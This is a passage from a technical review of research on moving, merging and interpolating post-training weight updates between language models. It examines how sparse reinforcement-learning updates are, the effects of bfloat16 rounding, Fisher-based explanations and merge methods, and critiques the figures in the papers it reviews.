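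The researchers tested four small instruction-tuned models on four sets of multiple-choice questions. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy changed with the transferred update and with a LoRA update trained directly on the recipient.

| Recipient | Update | ARC Challenge | ARC-Easy | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Transferred | +2.3 | +0.7 | 0.0 | +0.1 |
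| | Trained | +2.4 | −0.3 | −0.6 | +4.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transferred | +3.8 | +0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | Trained | +2.1 | +0.8 | +1.0 | −1.5 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Transferred | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| | Trained | +0.4 | 0.0 | +0.2 | +0.9 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Transferred | +0.3 | 0.0 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| | Trained | +1.2 | 0.0 | +0.6 | +2.0 |

Only two of the 16 transfers gained more than one point. The paper gives average relative gains of 0.85% for transferred updates and 0.98% for trained ones, but the 16 results in its main table average 0.67% and 1.32%. Direct training helped so little that the transfers had hardly any improvement to reproduce, and in several "comparable" results both gains are near zero.

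Xia and colleagues conclude that transfer works better between models with similar attention and activation functions, but their results are mixed. Averaged over three of the tests, transfer to Llama from Qwen2.5 1.5B raised scores by 1.7% in relative terms. Transfer from Gemma, whose design differs from Llama's, raised them by 2.6%, and transfer from Qwen2.5 3B lowered them by 0.2%. Simply resizing the update to fit raised Llama's ARC-Easy score from 82.6 to 83.2, almost as much as Cross-LoRA's 83.3, though it did nothing for ARC Challenge. Xia and colleagues report no comparison with a random update, so the 1.7% and 2.6% gains could come from almost any small change to the model.

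### The vocabulary as shared coordinates

Activations have different coordinates in every model, but two models with the same tokenizer score the same list of tokens. *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Choi and Sohn, 2026) uses this shared list to move a task from a large model to a small one. Its task vectors are changes to a model's activations, not weight differences. A model often does a task better when its prompt includes a few worked examples, and an in-context task vector imitates the effect of those examples so that later prompts can leave them out.

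To transfer the effect, they gave Qwen2.5-72B the examples and recorded its scores on 256 unlabelled questions. They ran Qwen2.5-7B on the same questions without examples. Ridge regression then fitted a matrix W that predicts, from the small model's final activations h, the difference between the large model's scores and the small model's own. For a new question, the corrected scores are

s = s_small + Wh

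On eight classification tasks, the small model averaged 58.8% without examples, 73.6% with a task vector made from its own activations, and 80.0% with the transferred one. The large model also averaged 80.0% with its own task vector, but the small model did about as well, at 80.6%, with the examples in its prompt.

Because of its regression target, this method is closer to distillation, in which one model learns to copy another's outputs, than to transferring an update. Unlike a logit offset, W pulls the small model towards the large model's complete answer, including its errors. On TREC, a test of sorting questions by the type of answer they need, the large model with examples scored 75.4% against the small one's 87.0%, and the transfer lowered the small model's task-vector accuracy from 84.3% to 71.2%.

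Kwon and colleagues tested transfer between models only on single-word labels. Within one model, their method raised Llama 3.1 8B's GSM8K accuracy from 22.3% to at most 28.6%, while putting examples in the prompt raised it to 49.7%. The method's use for longer answers is therefore doubtful even within a single model.

### Compared with plain addition

Adding the Llama 3.0 delta directly to Llama 3.1 closed the whole gap on IFEval and most of the gap on GSM8K, without calibration data or fitted parameters. Among the methods for models with different shapes, only ARIADNE comes close to this result on instruction following, and none comes close on mathematics. As with OLMo 2's delta on an early checkpoint, instruction following seems to transfer better than mathematical skill when donor and recipient are poorly matched.

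Most of this work has little to do with alignment, since THESEUS, Cross-LoRA and the in-context vectors were tested almost entirely on classification and multiple-choice questions. ARIADNE's refusal experiment does concern alignment, but it transfers an update that removes safety training, and both models already had that training. A harder test would be to transfer refusal from a small model that learned it to a larger base model that never did. The two models should also come from different developers, because ARIADNE's language tests used only Qwen2.5 models.

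## How few weights reinforcement learning appears to change

Comparing checkpoints from before and after training shows how many weights changed, while transferring a whole delta does not. In the best-known comparison, most weights had the same value after RL as before it. Much of that result depends on how computers store the weights, so it is weaker evidence that alignment is a small adjustment than it appears.

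### Counting unchanged weights

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published checkpoints from before and after RL, a term that in their paper includes preference training such as DPO. For weights θ⁰ before training and θ¹ after it, they define

update sparsity = 1 − ‖θ¹ − θ⁰‖₀ / n

where n is the number of weights and ‖·‖₀ counts the entries that aren't zero. They treat two values as equal if they differ by at most 10⁻⁵, to allow for limited numerical precision. This is accumulated sparsity, because it compares the start of a training stage with its end.

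RL left between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights unchanged across ten pairs of checkpoints and seven training algorithms. It left 86.0% unchanged even in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained for more than 8,000 steps directly from a base model. SFT left only 6% to 15% unchanged. The weights that RL changed were spread fairly evenly through the layers, except that the small normalisation layers hardly changed.

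To test whether the changed weights were enough for training to work, the researchers trained a model normally, noted which weights had changed, then retrained it from the same starting point with all the other weights frozen. With DPO, the second model averaged 41.9 on five benchmarks, compared with 40.3 for the first. With PRIME, an RL algorithm that also scores intermediate steps, the second model scored 72.2 on MATH500, compared with 69.8 for the first.

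The two models also ended with nearly the same weights, with 94.0% matching within the 10⁻⁵ tolerance for DPO and 90.5% for PRIME. Much of that agreement is automatic, because the frozen weights stayed at their starting values in the second model and had ended there in the first. All the weights matched at a looser tolerance of 10⁻⁴, but the learning rate was 5×10⁻⁷, so a weight would need about 200 steps in one direction to move that far. The test also requires a finished training run to identify which weights to leave free.

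Different runs from the same starting model tended to change the same weights. Two DPO runs with different random seeds each changed 36.7% of the weights. One run changed about 60.5% of the weights that the other changed, compared with 36.7% expected by chance. When the seed, data and algorithm all differed, PRIME changed 59.1% of the weights that DPO changed, compared with 23.0% expected by chance.

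### Sparse is not the same as low-rank

The number of weights that change doesn't determine the rank of the change, which is how many independent directions it has. Changing every diagonal entry of a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix alters only 0.1% of its entries, but the change has the full rank of 1,000. Adding the same nonzero number to every entry is a change of rank one, even though it alters the whole matrix.

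Mukherjee and colleagues measured the rank of the update in four RL-trained models and found averages between 99.2% and 99.8% of the maximum. This supports describing the updates as sparse but not low-rank. However, this measure of rank counts every direction in the update, however small, as with Altaf's small SFT update, and rounding the weights adds small scattered errors that can raise the rank to nearly its maximum.

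### Familiar and unfamiliar training data

Many RL algorithms include a penalty that keeps the model's outputs close to those of its starting point, which might explain why so few weights change. Mukherjee and colleagues trained a model with and without the penalty and found almost no difference, with 69.8% and 68.8% of weights unchanged. The kind of training data mattered much more:

| Training | Data | Unchanged weights |
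|---|---|---|
| DPO after SFT on similar data | Familiar | 81.4% |
| DPO without that SFT, two models | Unfamiliar | 6.8% and 7.7% |
| SFT on the model's own successful answers | Familiar | 91.2% |
| Repeated rounds of such SFT | Familiar | 69.4% |
| Ordinary SFT | Unfamiliar | 6.8% |

Preference training on unfamiliar data changed nearly every weight, while SFT on familiar data, meaning text close to what the model would already write, changed few. The small number of changed weights therefore seems to come from training close to the model's existing behaviour, not from RL itself. The evidence isn't fully controlled, because some of the checkpoints came from other teams, which may also have used different learning rates and training lengths.

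### How rounding hides small steps

The checkpoints in these comparisons store each weight in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with 128 evenly spaced values between each power of two and the next, so the spacing grows with the size of the weight. Around 0.01, neighbouring values are 2⁻¹⁴ apart, or about 6×10⁻⁵.

During RL, the optimizer (the program that turns gradients into weight changes) usually keeps a 32-bit master copy of every weight, which the training system rounds to bfloat16 to run the model. Suppose a weight near 0.01 starts exactly on a bfloat16 value. Its master copy must move about 3.05×10⁻⁵, half the gap between neighbouring bfloat16 values, before it rounds to a different one. At a typical RL learning rate, each step moves the weight by about 3×10⁻⁶.

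After ten steps in the same direction, the master copy has moved 3.0×10⁻⁵ and the rounded weight hasn't changed. The eleventh step crosses the edge of the cell, and the rounded weight jumps by 6×10⁻⁵. If the master copy keeps moving at the same rate, the rounded weight will jump again at steps 31 and 51.

Per-step sparsity compares the model before and after a single optimizer step. By that measure, this weight was unchanged in 48 of the first 51 steps. Under accumulated sparsity, it counts as changed from the eleventh step on. Per-step sparsity can therefore be 99% while accumulated sparsity is much lower.

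Some systems train directly in bfloat16 without keeping a higher-precision master copy of the weights. An update too small to change a weight is then lost instead of adding to later ones. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) finds that such training needs a larger learning rate to make up for the lost updates.

### Sparsity at each step

Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, trained five models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights for 400 steps of RLVR each and compared the rounded weights bit by bit after every step. On average, about 99% of the weights were unchanged at each step, and the figure never fell below 98%. But about 99% of the gradients were non-zero, so training was pushing almost every weight to change.

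The sizes of the weights explain most of this difference. The median weight in these models was between 0.010 and 0.018, and about 95% to 98% of the weights were large enough that one typical step would usually leave the rounded value unchanged. Miahi and Belilovsky estimate that a weight of 0.01 needs about 13 steps to leave its cell, which is slightly more than the 11 steps above because they use an approximate cell size.

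Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, measured one training run of a 30-billion-weight Qwen3 model in four number formats:

| Format | Weights unchanged per step |
|---|---|
| 32-bit | 0.54% |
| 16-bit (FP16) | 97.57% |
| 16-bit (bfloat16) | 99.39% |
| 8-bit (FP8) | 99.93% |

The optimizer made the same updates in every row. FP16 has finer spacing than bfloat16, so more of the changes are visible, and nearly all of them appear in the 32-bit master copy. In bfloat16, at least 98% of weights were unchanged per step, across models with 8 billion to 671 billion weights.

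Engineers measure how many weights change because RL systems must repeatedly send updated weights from the machines that train the model to the machines that generate its answers. Miahi and Belilovsky's system sends only the changed values, which reduced the transfer for a 7-billion-weight model from 14 gigabytes to 108 megabytes. Hugging Face's *Shipping a Trillion Parameters With a Hub Bucket* (2026) describes an attempt to use the optimizer's records to predict which rounded weights would change. This method identified only about 30% of them, so the developers compare the weights before and after each step.

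Accumulated sparsity depends on both per-step sparsity and whether the same weights keep changing. If a random 0.6% of the weights changed at each step, only about 16% would remain unchanged after 300 steps. In the 30-billion-weight run, however, 72% to 77% of the positions that changed at the tenth step had already changed at an earlier one, compared with about 6% expected for random positions. Small weights probably account for much of this overlap, since their cells are narrow and they cross the edges often.

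### Hidden changes can alter behaviour

Rounding can remove weight changes that affect accuracy. Gao and Gao (2026), in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, tested this on 64 logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars. After one optimizer step, accuracy rose from 17% to 84% when the model ran with its 32-bit weights. With rounded weights, accuracy stayed at 19% for three steps.

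The size of that jump calls for caution, because accuracy took 19 steps to reach 79% in a longer run with the researchers' improved rounding method. The test still shows that small changes across nearly all the weights can together have a large effect. In their main experiments, the rounded model changed only 0.4% to 0.5% of its weights per step and lagged 50 to 150 steps behind the master copy.

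Their improved method, Fair Cast, rounds each weight up or down at random, with probabilities that make the average equal to the master value. It also computes the training loss on the same rounded weights that generate the answers. Across 25 matched comparisons, it raised accuracy by 6.1 points on average over ordinary rounding, and it won by more than a point in 18 of them. With ordinary rounding, the master copy sometimes scored 12 to 50 points lower than its own rounded version, so changes hidden by rounding can also do harm.

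### Accumulated sparsity with better measures

The fixed 10⁻⁵ tolerance causes a separate problem. For weights smaller than about 0.002, neighbouring bfloat16 values are less than 10⁻⁵ apart, so the tolerance can hide changes that the format records. In the appendix to their 2025 paper, Mukherjee and colleagues show how much the result depends on the tolerance:

| Model and training algorithm | Unchanged, tolerance 10⁻⁵ | Unchanged, tolerance 10⁻⁸ |
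|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, DPO | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| Tülu 3 70B, DPO | 95.2% | 87.6% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B, GRPO | 68.5% | 68.1% |
| Eurus 7B, KTO | 96.0% | 71.8% |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B, PPO | 80.8% | 52.5% |

GRPO and PPO are RL algorithms, and KTO is a form of preference training. The highest figure in the original comparison, 96.0%, falls by 24 points.

*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the fixed tolerance with a relative one, counting a weight as unchanged if it differs by no more than 0.1% of its size. Neighbouring bfloat16 values differ by at least 0.39%, so a weight counts as unchanged only if its stored value is identical. By this measure, 36% to 92% of weights were unchanged after RL, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after SFT. The two lowest RL figures came from long runs on a 1.5-billion-weight model.

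Longer training tends to change more weights. *Sparsity Curse* (2026), which studies merging RL-trained models, reports that sparsity fell steadily during PPO training in models with one and four billion weights. Sparsity also fell in Mukherjee and colleagues' PRIME run, but levelled off at around 80%.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation*, compared training methods on Qwen3-8B. SFT on the base model left 8.1% of the weights unchanged. Starting from the resulting checkpoint, RLVR left 77.2% unchanged, and training on a stronger model's judgements of the model's own answers left 51.6% unchanged. RL therefore still changes fewer weights than SFT under a better measurement, though the difference is smaller in some models than the first figures suggested.

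Other definitions of "changed" produce very different counts. *What Broke & Why* (2026) counts a weight as changed only if it moved by more than 1% of the standard deviation of the weights in its matrix. By that definition, no weight changed in a 14-billion-weight model after 200 steps of RL that trained all its weights.

### The three-gate account

Rounding can hide a change, but it doesn't explain why RL makes such small changes or where they occur. Zhu and colleagues propose a theory with three parts, which they call gates.

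The first is a limit on how far each step can change the model's outputs. RL trains on the model's own answers, and common algorithms restrict how much the probabilities of those answers can change at once. The researchers show that this also limits the change in the weights. If K is the largest allowed change in the output probabilities, measured by KL divergence, and every direction of the update affects the outputs with a sensitivity of at least μ, then for small steps

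‖Δ‖ ≤ √(2K/μ)

The second gate is the structure that pretraining gave the weight matrices. Each pretrained matrix has a few strong directions, where changes affect the outputs most. The theory predicts that RL's small steps will mostly avoid these and follow directions where a step of the same size affects the model less. The third gate is bfloat16, which hides the smallest changes, so an existing tendency to change some weights more than others looks like a sharp division between changed and unchanged weights.

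Zhu and colleagues compared five RL runs that started from the same 1.5-billion-weight model but used different data and algorithms. In one layer, 55% to 60% of the weights that changed in at least one of two runs changed in both, compared with 37% to 47% by chance. The changed weights formed stripes along the rows or columns of the matrices. Most of the apparent sparsity disappeared when the researchers raised the learning rate, so they describe numerical precision as amplifying the pattern rather than causing it.

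In their most direct test, they rotated or reordered the weights in two layers of Qwen3-4B without changing what the model computes. Symmetries of this kind make separately trained models incompatible. When they trained the altered model, the overlap between the weights that changed and those that changed in an ordinary run fell to chance in those two layers and stayed high in the others.

This shows that the pattern depends on how the pretrained weights are arranged, but it doesn't separate the effect of geometry from the effect of rounding. Rotating a matrix also changes the size of each weight, which changes its rounding cell. Small weights cross cell boundaries more easily in any run, so the changed weights would overlap somewhat between runs even if the underlying updates had no preferred location. Shen and colleagues found that 73% of the weights that visibly changed under RLVR were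 among the smallest 30%.

Measurements of whole matrices are less sensitive to this problem. In a representative layer of Shen and colleagues' models, SFT rotated some of the strongest directions by more than 10 degrees, while RLVR rotated them by less than 0.5 degrees. This fits the theory, but a smaller update of any kind would also tend to rotate them less.

### Unequal gradients

Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, offer an explanation that doesn't depend on rounding. For each weight θᵢ, they calculate

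Fᵢ = average of (∂ log p(y) / ∂θᵢ)²

over answers y that the model itself writes. This quantity, the diagonal Fisher information, measures how strongly a small change in one weight affects the probabilities of the model's own answers. They prove that the size of the average gradient for that weight is at most s√Fᵢ, where s depends on the training method and its reward.

Most weights have a small Fᵢ when the model continues its own text. For example, after "She drank a cup of", changing a weight may raise the scores of "tea" and "coffee" equally, which leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. This helps explain why training on familiar data changes few weights. Nearly all the gradients can be non-zero, as Miahi and Belilovsky found, while only a few are large.

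The theory can also be tested by choosing the weights before any RL. The researchers selected the weights of Qwen3-1.7B-Base with the largest Fᵢ and trained only those. Training 0.1% of the weights produced 85% of full training's improvement on MATH500, and training 5% produced 99%. Random selections of the same size did substantially worse. Zhang and colleagues caution that other sets of weights might also support learning.

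### The role of the optimizer

AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models, largely removes these differences in gradient size. It divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. So a weight with a steady gradient of 1 and another with a steady gradient of 0.001 both move by about the learning rate at each step. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) multiplies the gradient by the learning rate, so the first weight would move a thousand times as far as the second.

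Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained models with each optimizer in *Do We Need Adam?*. The table shows accumulated sparsity with the 10⁻⁵ tolerance. Effective rank is the number of directions needed to account for 99% of the update's squared size, as a percentage of the maximum.

| Model and training tasks | Unchanged, AdamW | Unchanged, SGD | Effective rank, AdamW | Effective rank, SGD |
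|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 91.30% | 99.99% | 88% | 26% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, mathematics | 91.09% | 99.94% | 88% | 24% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, programming | 92.01% | 99.94% | 88% | 24% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, varied puzzles | 86.69% | 99.84% | 87% | 26% |

SGD did about as well as AdamW. With answers of up to 8,000 tokens, Qwen3-8B averaged 70.0 with SGD and 69.5 with AdamW on six tests of mathematics and science. On programming problems, Qwen3-1.7B scored more than eight points higher with SGD. The paper emphasizes that SGD changed fewer than 0.02% of the weights, but this share reached 0.46% in some settings.

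Two runs with similar scores can therefore differ by a factor of several hundred in how many weights they change. The 9% of weights that AdamW changed in Qwen3-8B can't all have been necessary for the improvement, since SGD achieved about the same with 0.01%. SGD's updates were also concentrated in far fewer directions, so sparsity and low effective rank occurred together in this case. Changes too small to exceed the tolerance may still have contributed to the result.

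### How much of the model is involved

Together, the figures show that RL usually leaves most stored weights unchanged. The tests with frozen weights also show that training a small, well-chosen part of a model can produce most of the gain. This supports one version of the claim that alignment is low-dimensional, at least for improvements in mathematics.

Even if reinforcement learning changes few weights, the unchanged weights still take part in every calculation, and the effect of a changed weight depends on the weights around it. The update may therefore work only in the model where training produced it.

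The changes are also spread throughout the network. In Hu and colleagues' 30-billion-weight run, only about 5% to 6% of the weight matrices and other parameter groups had no visible change at a given step, so the locations of the changes don't single out an "alignment module" in a few layers.

Sparse changes from RL don't make the whole post-training delta sparse. Tülu 3 8B went through SFT before DPO, and SFT changed most of its weights, so its total delta from the base model is dense even though the DPO delta is sparse. These findings therefore give little support to the experiments that moved Llama's complete post-training delta.

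Publishing checkpoints in bfloat16 also loses information that matters for transfer, because subtracting one checkpoint from another recovers only the changes that survived rounding. *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that RL moved the weights of the released Olmo 3 RL-Zero models by only about one representable step. The paper combines such updates and stores the resulting models in 32-bit numbers, because rounding them back to bfloat16 distorted them.

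## Whether reinforcement-learning deltas can be moved and combined

RL usually leaves most of a model's stored weights unchanged, so one might expect two RL updates to combine easily. If each changed a random 10% of the weights, they would overlap on only about 1%.

Researchers have tried both merging, which adds several deltas to the base model they all came from, and moving, which adds one delta to a different model. Both operations produce a model that no training run has reached, like the fourth corner in the earlier example. Merging combines post-training deltas with each other, while moving combines one such delta with whatever separates the recipient from the donor's base. Success at one operation is therefore only weak evidence about the other.

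### Merging models from different teams

In *Sparsity Curse*, researchers merged pairs of published mathematics models that different teams had trained from the same base. They used several standard methods:

- plain averaging of the two models' weights, which applies each delta at half strength
- task arithmetic, which adds both deltas to the base
- TIES, which drops the smallest changes and, where the deltas disagree in sign, keeps the sign with the greater magnitude behind it
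- DARE, which drops changes at random and enlarges the rest

The table shows one RLVR pair and one SFT pair, all trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| Model | RLVR pair: GSM8K | RLVR pair: MATH | SFT pair: GSM8K | SFT pair: MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared base | 86.0 | 71.5 | 86.0 | 71.5 |
| First parent | 87.3 | 72.5 | 86.8 | 71.5 |
| Second parent | 90.8 | 80.1 | 86.2 | 45.5 |
| Plain average | 82.4 | 63.0 | 94.2 | 71.9 |
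| Task arithmetic | 78.7 | 54.3 | 92.0 | 71.3 |
| TIES | 74.9 | 55.0 | 90.9 | 71.1 |
| DARE | 83.2 | 63.4 | 95.5 | 72.3 |

Every merging method produced an RLVR model that performed worse than both of its parents and the base model, which had no RL. The other two RLVR pairs of this size showed the same pattern. On GSM8K, the same methods produced a merged SFT model that performed better than both of its parents.

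The researchers note that the SFT models' original accuracy was not high. This hardly weakens the comparison on GSM8K, since the SFT pair averaged 86.5 before merging and one of the RLVR pairs averaged 85.8. It matters a great deal on MATH, where one SFT parent had fallen 26 points below the base and merging only brought the pair back to about the base's level.

The contrast is weaker in the 1.5B models. The merged SFT models scored at most 70.5 on GSM8K, against 76.6 for the better parent, and with all four methods they scored below their parents' average on MATH. The merged RLVR models lost accuracy on MATH but stayed well above their base, which scored 33.9. The evidence that SFT models merge well and RLVR models don't therefore comes largely from one SFT pair and one test.

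### Why the merged models get worse

The researchers compared the updates of two RLVR models layer by layer and found them nearly orthogonal. In their account, SFT runs settle in a broad shared region, but each RL run finds its own shortcut to better answers, so an average of two RLVR models falls between incompatible solutions.

The damage depends on how the two updates interact, and orthogonality alone can't explain it. Unrelated directions in a space with billions of dimensions are almost always nearly orthogonal, and orthogonal deltas don't cancel when added. The two changes in the x²y² example are exactly orthogonal but still do harm together, so sparse updates can interfere even when they change none of the same weights.

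The overlap between updates fits this picture. The two RLVR models in the table changed about 14% and 23% of their weights, so by chance both would have changed about 3% of the same weights. They actually had 11.5% in common, and about half of those changed in opposite directions, as expected by chance. Opposite changes don't seem to be the main problem either. Merging a mathematics model with a programming model by plain averaging cut the HumanEval score from the programming model's 36.6 to 15.2, even though only 1.9% of the weights had moved in opposite directions.

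They also plotted the activations of one layer in two dimensions. The SFT parents and their average lay along a broad ridge of frequently used activations, while the averaged RLVR model lay off a sharp peak. By their measure, one of the RLVR parents was also off the peak, even though that model works.

### A repair method

SAR-Merging combines the two models' changes one weight at a time. It adds the changes if they have the same sign or if only one model changed the weight. If the signs conflict, it keeps the change from the model with the larger diagonal Fisher information for that weight, measured on a small validation set. It then randomly drops a fifth of the smaller changes that only one model made and scales up the rest.

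For the RLVR pair in the table, this gave 86.6 on GSM8K and 70.8 on MATH, far better than the standard methods but about level with the base, so the merge in effect lost the gains from both RL runs. Without the Fisher rule, the scores were 82.9 and 63.5. Results were better at 1.5B, where one repaired merge scored 68.3 on GSM8K, against 58.6 and 67.2 for its parents, and 58.7 on MATH, against 52.8 and 67.5. The researchers acknowledge that in most settings the merged model still does worse than its better parent.

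### Merging under controlled conditions

Comparing both kinds of model on matched training tasks gives the opposite result. In *Enough is as good as a feast*, Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B separately on mathematics, programming, instruction following, logic puzzles and ranking, once with SFT and once with GRPO. They then merged the models in pairs and measured how much of its own skill each model kept.

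Merging with TIES lowered the RL models' average score from 72.2 to 67.1, or 7%, and the SFT models' average from 65.1 to 49.9, or 23%. (The paper gives 19%, but its average for the unmerged SFT models doesn't match the five scores it lists.) Plain averaging lowered the RL models' score by 17%. RL models also kept more of their skill than SFT models in tests with two other RL algorithms and two other base models.

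Ren and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the size of the updates. For mathematics, the SFT update had a norm of 6.50 and the RL update 0.78. For programming, the norms were 7.75 and 0.71. The interaction between two updates grows with the product of their norms, so with equal curvature it would be about 90 times smaller for the RL pair. SFT on the model's own correct answers gave updates of intermediate size, which suggests that training on familiar text accounts for much of the difference in size.

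McClendon (2026), in *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, also found that nearly orthogonal RL updates can be merged without much harm. He trained one LoRA update on easy tasks and another on medium ones from AppWorld, a test in which a model operates simulated apps. The updates had a cosine similarity of 0.06 to 0.10. Two merged models completed 14.3% and 15.5% of 168 test tasks, compared with 12.5% and 13.7% for the separately trained models and 16.1% for a model trained jointly on both kinds of task. These differences are too small to rank the methods, but on a measure that gives partial credit, the merged models did significantly worse than the jointly trained one.

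These studies are compatible with *Sparsity Curse* if the published models had moved farther from their base, or in more incompatible ways, than models trained briefly with one recipe. None of the experiments tests this. *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026) identifies a simpler problem, that averaging dilutes changes only one agent made. Its method, RAM, keeps those changes at full strength, but it did no better than the other standard methods on the 7B RLVR pair, scoring 73.0 on GSM8K. So far, RL updates have merged with modest losses under matched conditions, but sparsity doesn't guarantee this.

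### Connectivity between training methods

In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) asked whether different training methods reach connected solutions. They trained LoRA updates for Qwen3-4B-Instruct on one fixed set of answers from a stronger model, using SFT, three variants of SFT, DPO and an offline version of GRPO. SFT and two of its variants, RFT and RIFT, produced almost the same update, with cosine similarities of about 0.97. DPO's update was nearly orthogonal to these three.

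To test whether two updates were connected, they interpolated between them and measured the loss on the correct final answer, placed directly after a GSM8K question. Between SFT and offline GRPO, the loss rose steadily from 2.06 to 4.93, the loss of GRPO itself, so they judged the two connected. Between RIFT and DPO, they report a sharp barrier, with the loss rising from 3.82 to 7.06 to 8.64.

But 8.64 is the DPO model's own loss. If a loss barrier means that loss along the path exceeds the loss at the worse endpoint, the quoted figures show no barrier, only loss rising towards the DPO model. Despite its high loss, that model was the most accurate of the six, at 93.5% on GSM8K against 87% to 88% for the others.

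Nikolich and colleagues warn that the measure is sensitive to answer length. The DPO model's correct solutions to competition problems had a median length of 5,100 characters, compared with 1,100 for SFT, so the DPO model gives a low probability to an answer with no working. They still conclude that interpolation destroys the solution "even discounting length". The accuracy of the mixtures would be better evidence. DPO also used a learning rate ten times lower, so its different position may not come from the method itself.

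Another of their results bears on the orthogonality argument. Two SFT runs with different random seeds had a cosine similarity of only 0.07 at the lowest learning rate, yet there was no barrier when interpolating between runs with different seeds. The low similarity came mostly from LoRA's random starting matrix. So low similarity between updates is not evidence that they are incompatible.

### Moving a reasoning delta

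Zbeeb, Hammoud and Ghanem (2025), in *Reasoning Vectors*, isolated the effect of RL by subtracting the weights of an SFT model from those of one trained further with GRPO on the same data. Adding the difference to Alibaba's Qwen2.5 Instruct models, which share the two source models' pretraining, raised GSM8K accuracy from 45.1% to 47.7% at 1.5B and from 55.3% to 58.9% at 7B. Accuracy reached 50.0% and 60.3% with an added instruction to think step by step, but the baselines did not have that instruction.

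Subtracting the vector cut the 1.5B model's accuracy to 33.4%. This is weak evidence that the vector contains reasoning ability, because a random change can also severely reduce accuracy. The baselines are also suspiciously low, given that Rinaldi and colleagues measured 73.9% for a 3B Qwen2.5 model. Some of the gain may therefore come from answering in the expected format. Each result comes from one run.

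The gains in *Enhancing Japanese Large Language Models with Reasoning Vectors* are larger, but the donor, s1-32B, learned to reason through SFT. The researchers subtracted the weights of the donor's Qwen starting model from the donor's own and added the difference to a Japanese version of Qwen2.5 32B. Correct answers rose from 4 to 10 out of 30 on a Japanese translation of AIME 2024, and from 7 to 16 on the English original. The donor got 9 right in Japanese and 14 in English.

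The grading counts an answer as correct if the right number appears anywhere in it. This favours long solutions, which mention many numbers, so the test may overstate the improvement. Even if the improvement is as large as reported, the test shows that an SFT reasoning delta can be moved to a related model and provides little evidence about RL.

### SFT, DPO and RL stages

The best evidence on moving RL changes comes from the appendix to Lin and colleagues' paper. They moved the total delta after each stage of post-training, so they never moved the RL change without the SFT and DPO changes before it. Comparing successive stages shows what RL added. The table gives GSM8K accuracy, with the Tülu 3 delta in the first two rows and the OLMo 2 7B delta in the others.

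| Recipient | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR | Added by RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (Tülu's own base) | 76.2 | 84.1 | 87.9 | +3.8 |
| Llama 3.0 8B | 71.8 | 81.1 | 85.1 | +4.0 |
| OLMo 2 7B (own base) | 71.7 | 82.5 | 85.3 | +2.8 |
| OLMo 2, 7,000 steps into mid-training | 71.1 | 79.9 | 82.8 | +2.9 |
| OLMo 2, before mid-training | 31.7 | 40.4 | 40.2 | −0.2 |

The gain from RL carried over in full to the two closely related recipients but disappeared on the OLMo checkpoint from before mid-training. DPO still added 8.7 points there, so RL's benefit on this test seems to depend more than DPO's on what the recipient has already learned. The RL gains are small, about 40 to 50 questions out of 1,319, and don't appear consistently on other tests. On MATH, the RLVR stage raised the score by 1.0 point on Tülu's own base and lowered it by 0.5 points on Llama 3.0.

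A version of Tülu trained with GRPO also transferred well. Its total delta raised Llama 3.0 from 55.6 to 85.8 on GSM8K and from 34.5 to 82.6 on IFEval, compared with 89.9 and 84.1 for the donor. These experiments show that a full post-training delta ending in RL can be transferred between closely related models, but not that the RL part alone would work on a model that hasn't gone through the earlier stages.

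### Between instruct and thinking models

Interpolating between two post-trained versions of a model is easier, because both endpoints already work. In *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation*, Yang, Si and colleagues (2026) mixed Instruct models, which answer briefly, with Thinking models, which reason at length first. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics tests and, in brackets, the share of answers that used explicit thinking.

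| Share of the Thinking model | Qwen3-4B pair | Qwen2.5-Math-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.4 (0%) | 34.6 (0%) |
| 0.3 | 81.0 (0%) | 52.0 (0%) |
| 0.5 | 85.3 (64%) | 57.6 (18%) |
| 0.7 | 89.9 (100%) | 66.2 (79%) |
| 1 | 88.2 (100%) | 67.3 (100%) |

At a share of 0.7, the Qwen3 mixture was slightly more accurate than the Thinking model and used about 27% fewer tokens. Yang and colleagues describe the change as smooth, but the proportion of answers that include thinking jumps from zero to 64% between shares of 0.3 and 0.5. The 7B pair did worse on AIME 2024, where its midpoint wrote almost as many tokens as the Thinking model but scored 20.0, the same as the Instruct model.

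They infer linear mode connectivity from a cosine similarity above 0.99 between the two models' weights. Altaf's random change showed that this test is too weak. *The Thinking Spectrum* (2025) finds that the same two Qwen3-4B models differ far more than models usually chosen for merging. The accuracy of the mixtures is better evidence that the path between the two models is usable, but it doesn't show that the difference between their weights would work on another base model.

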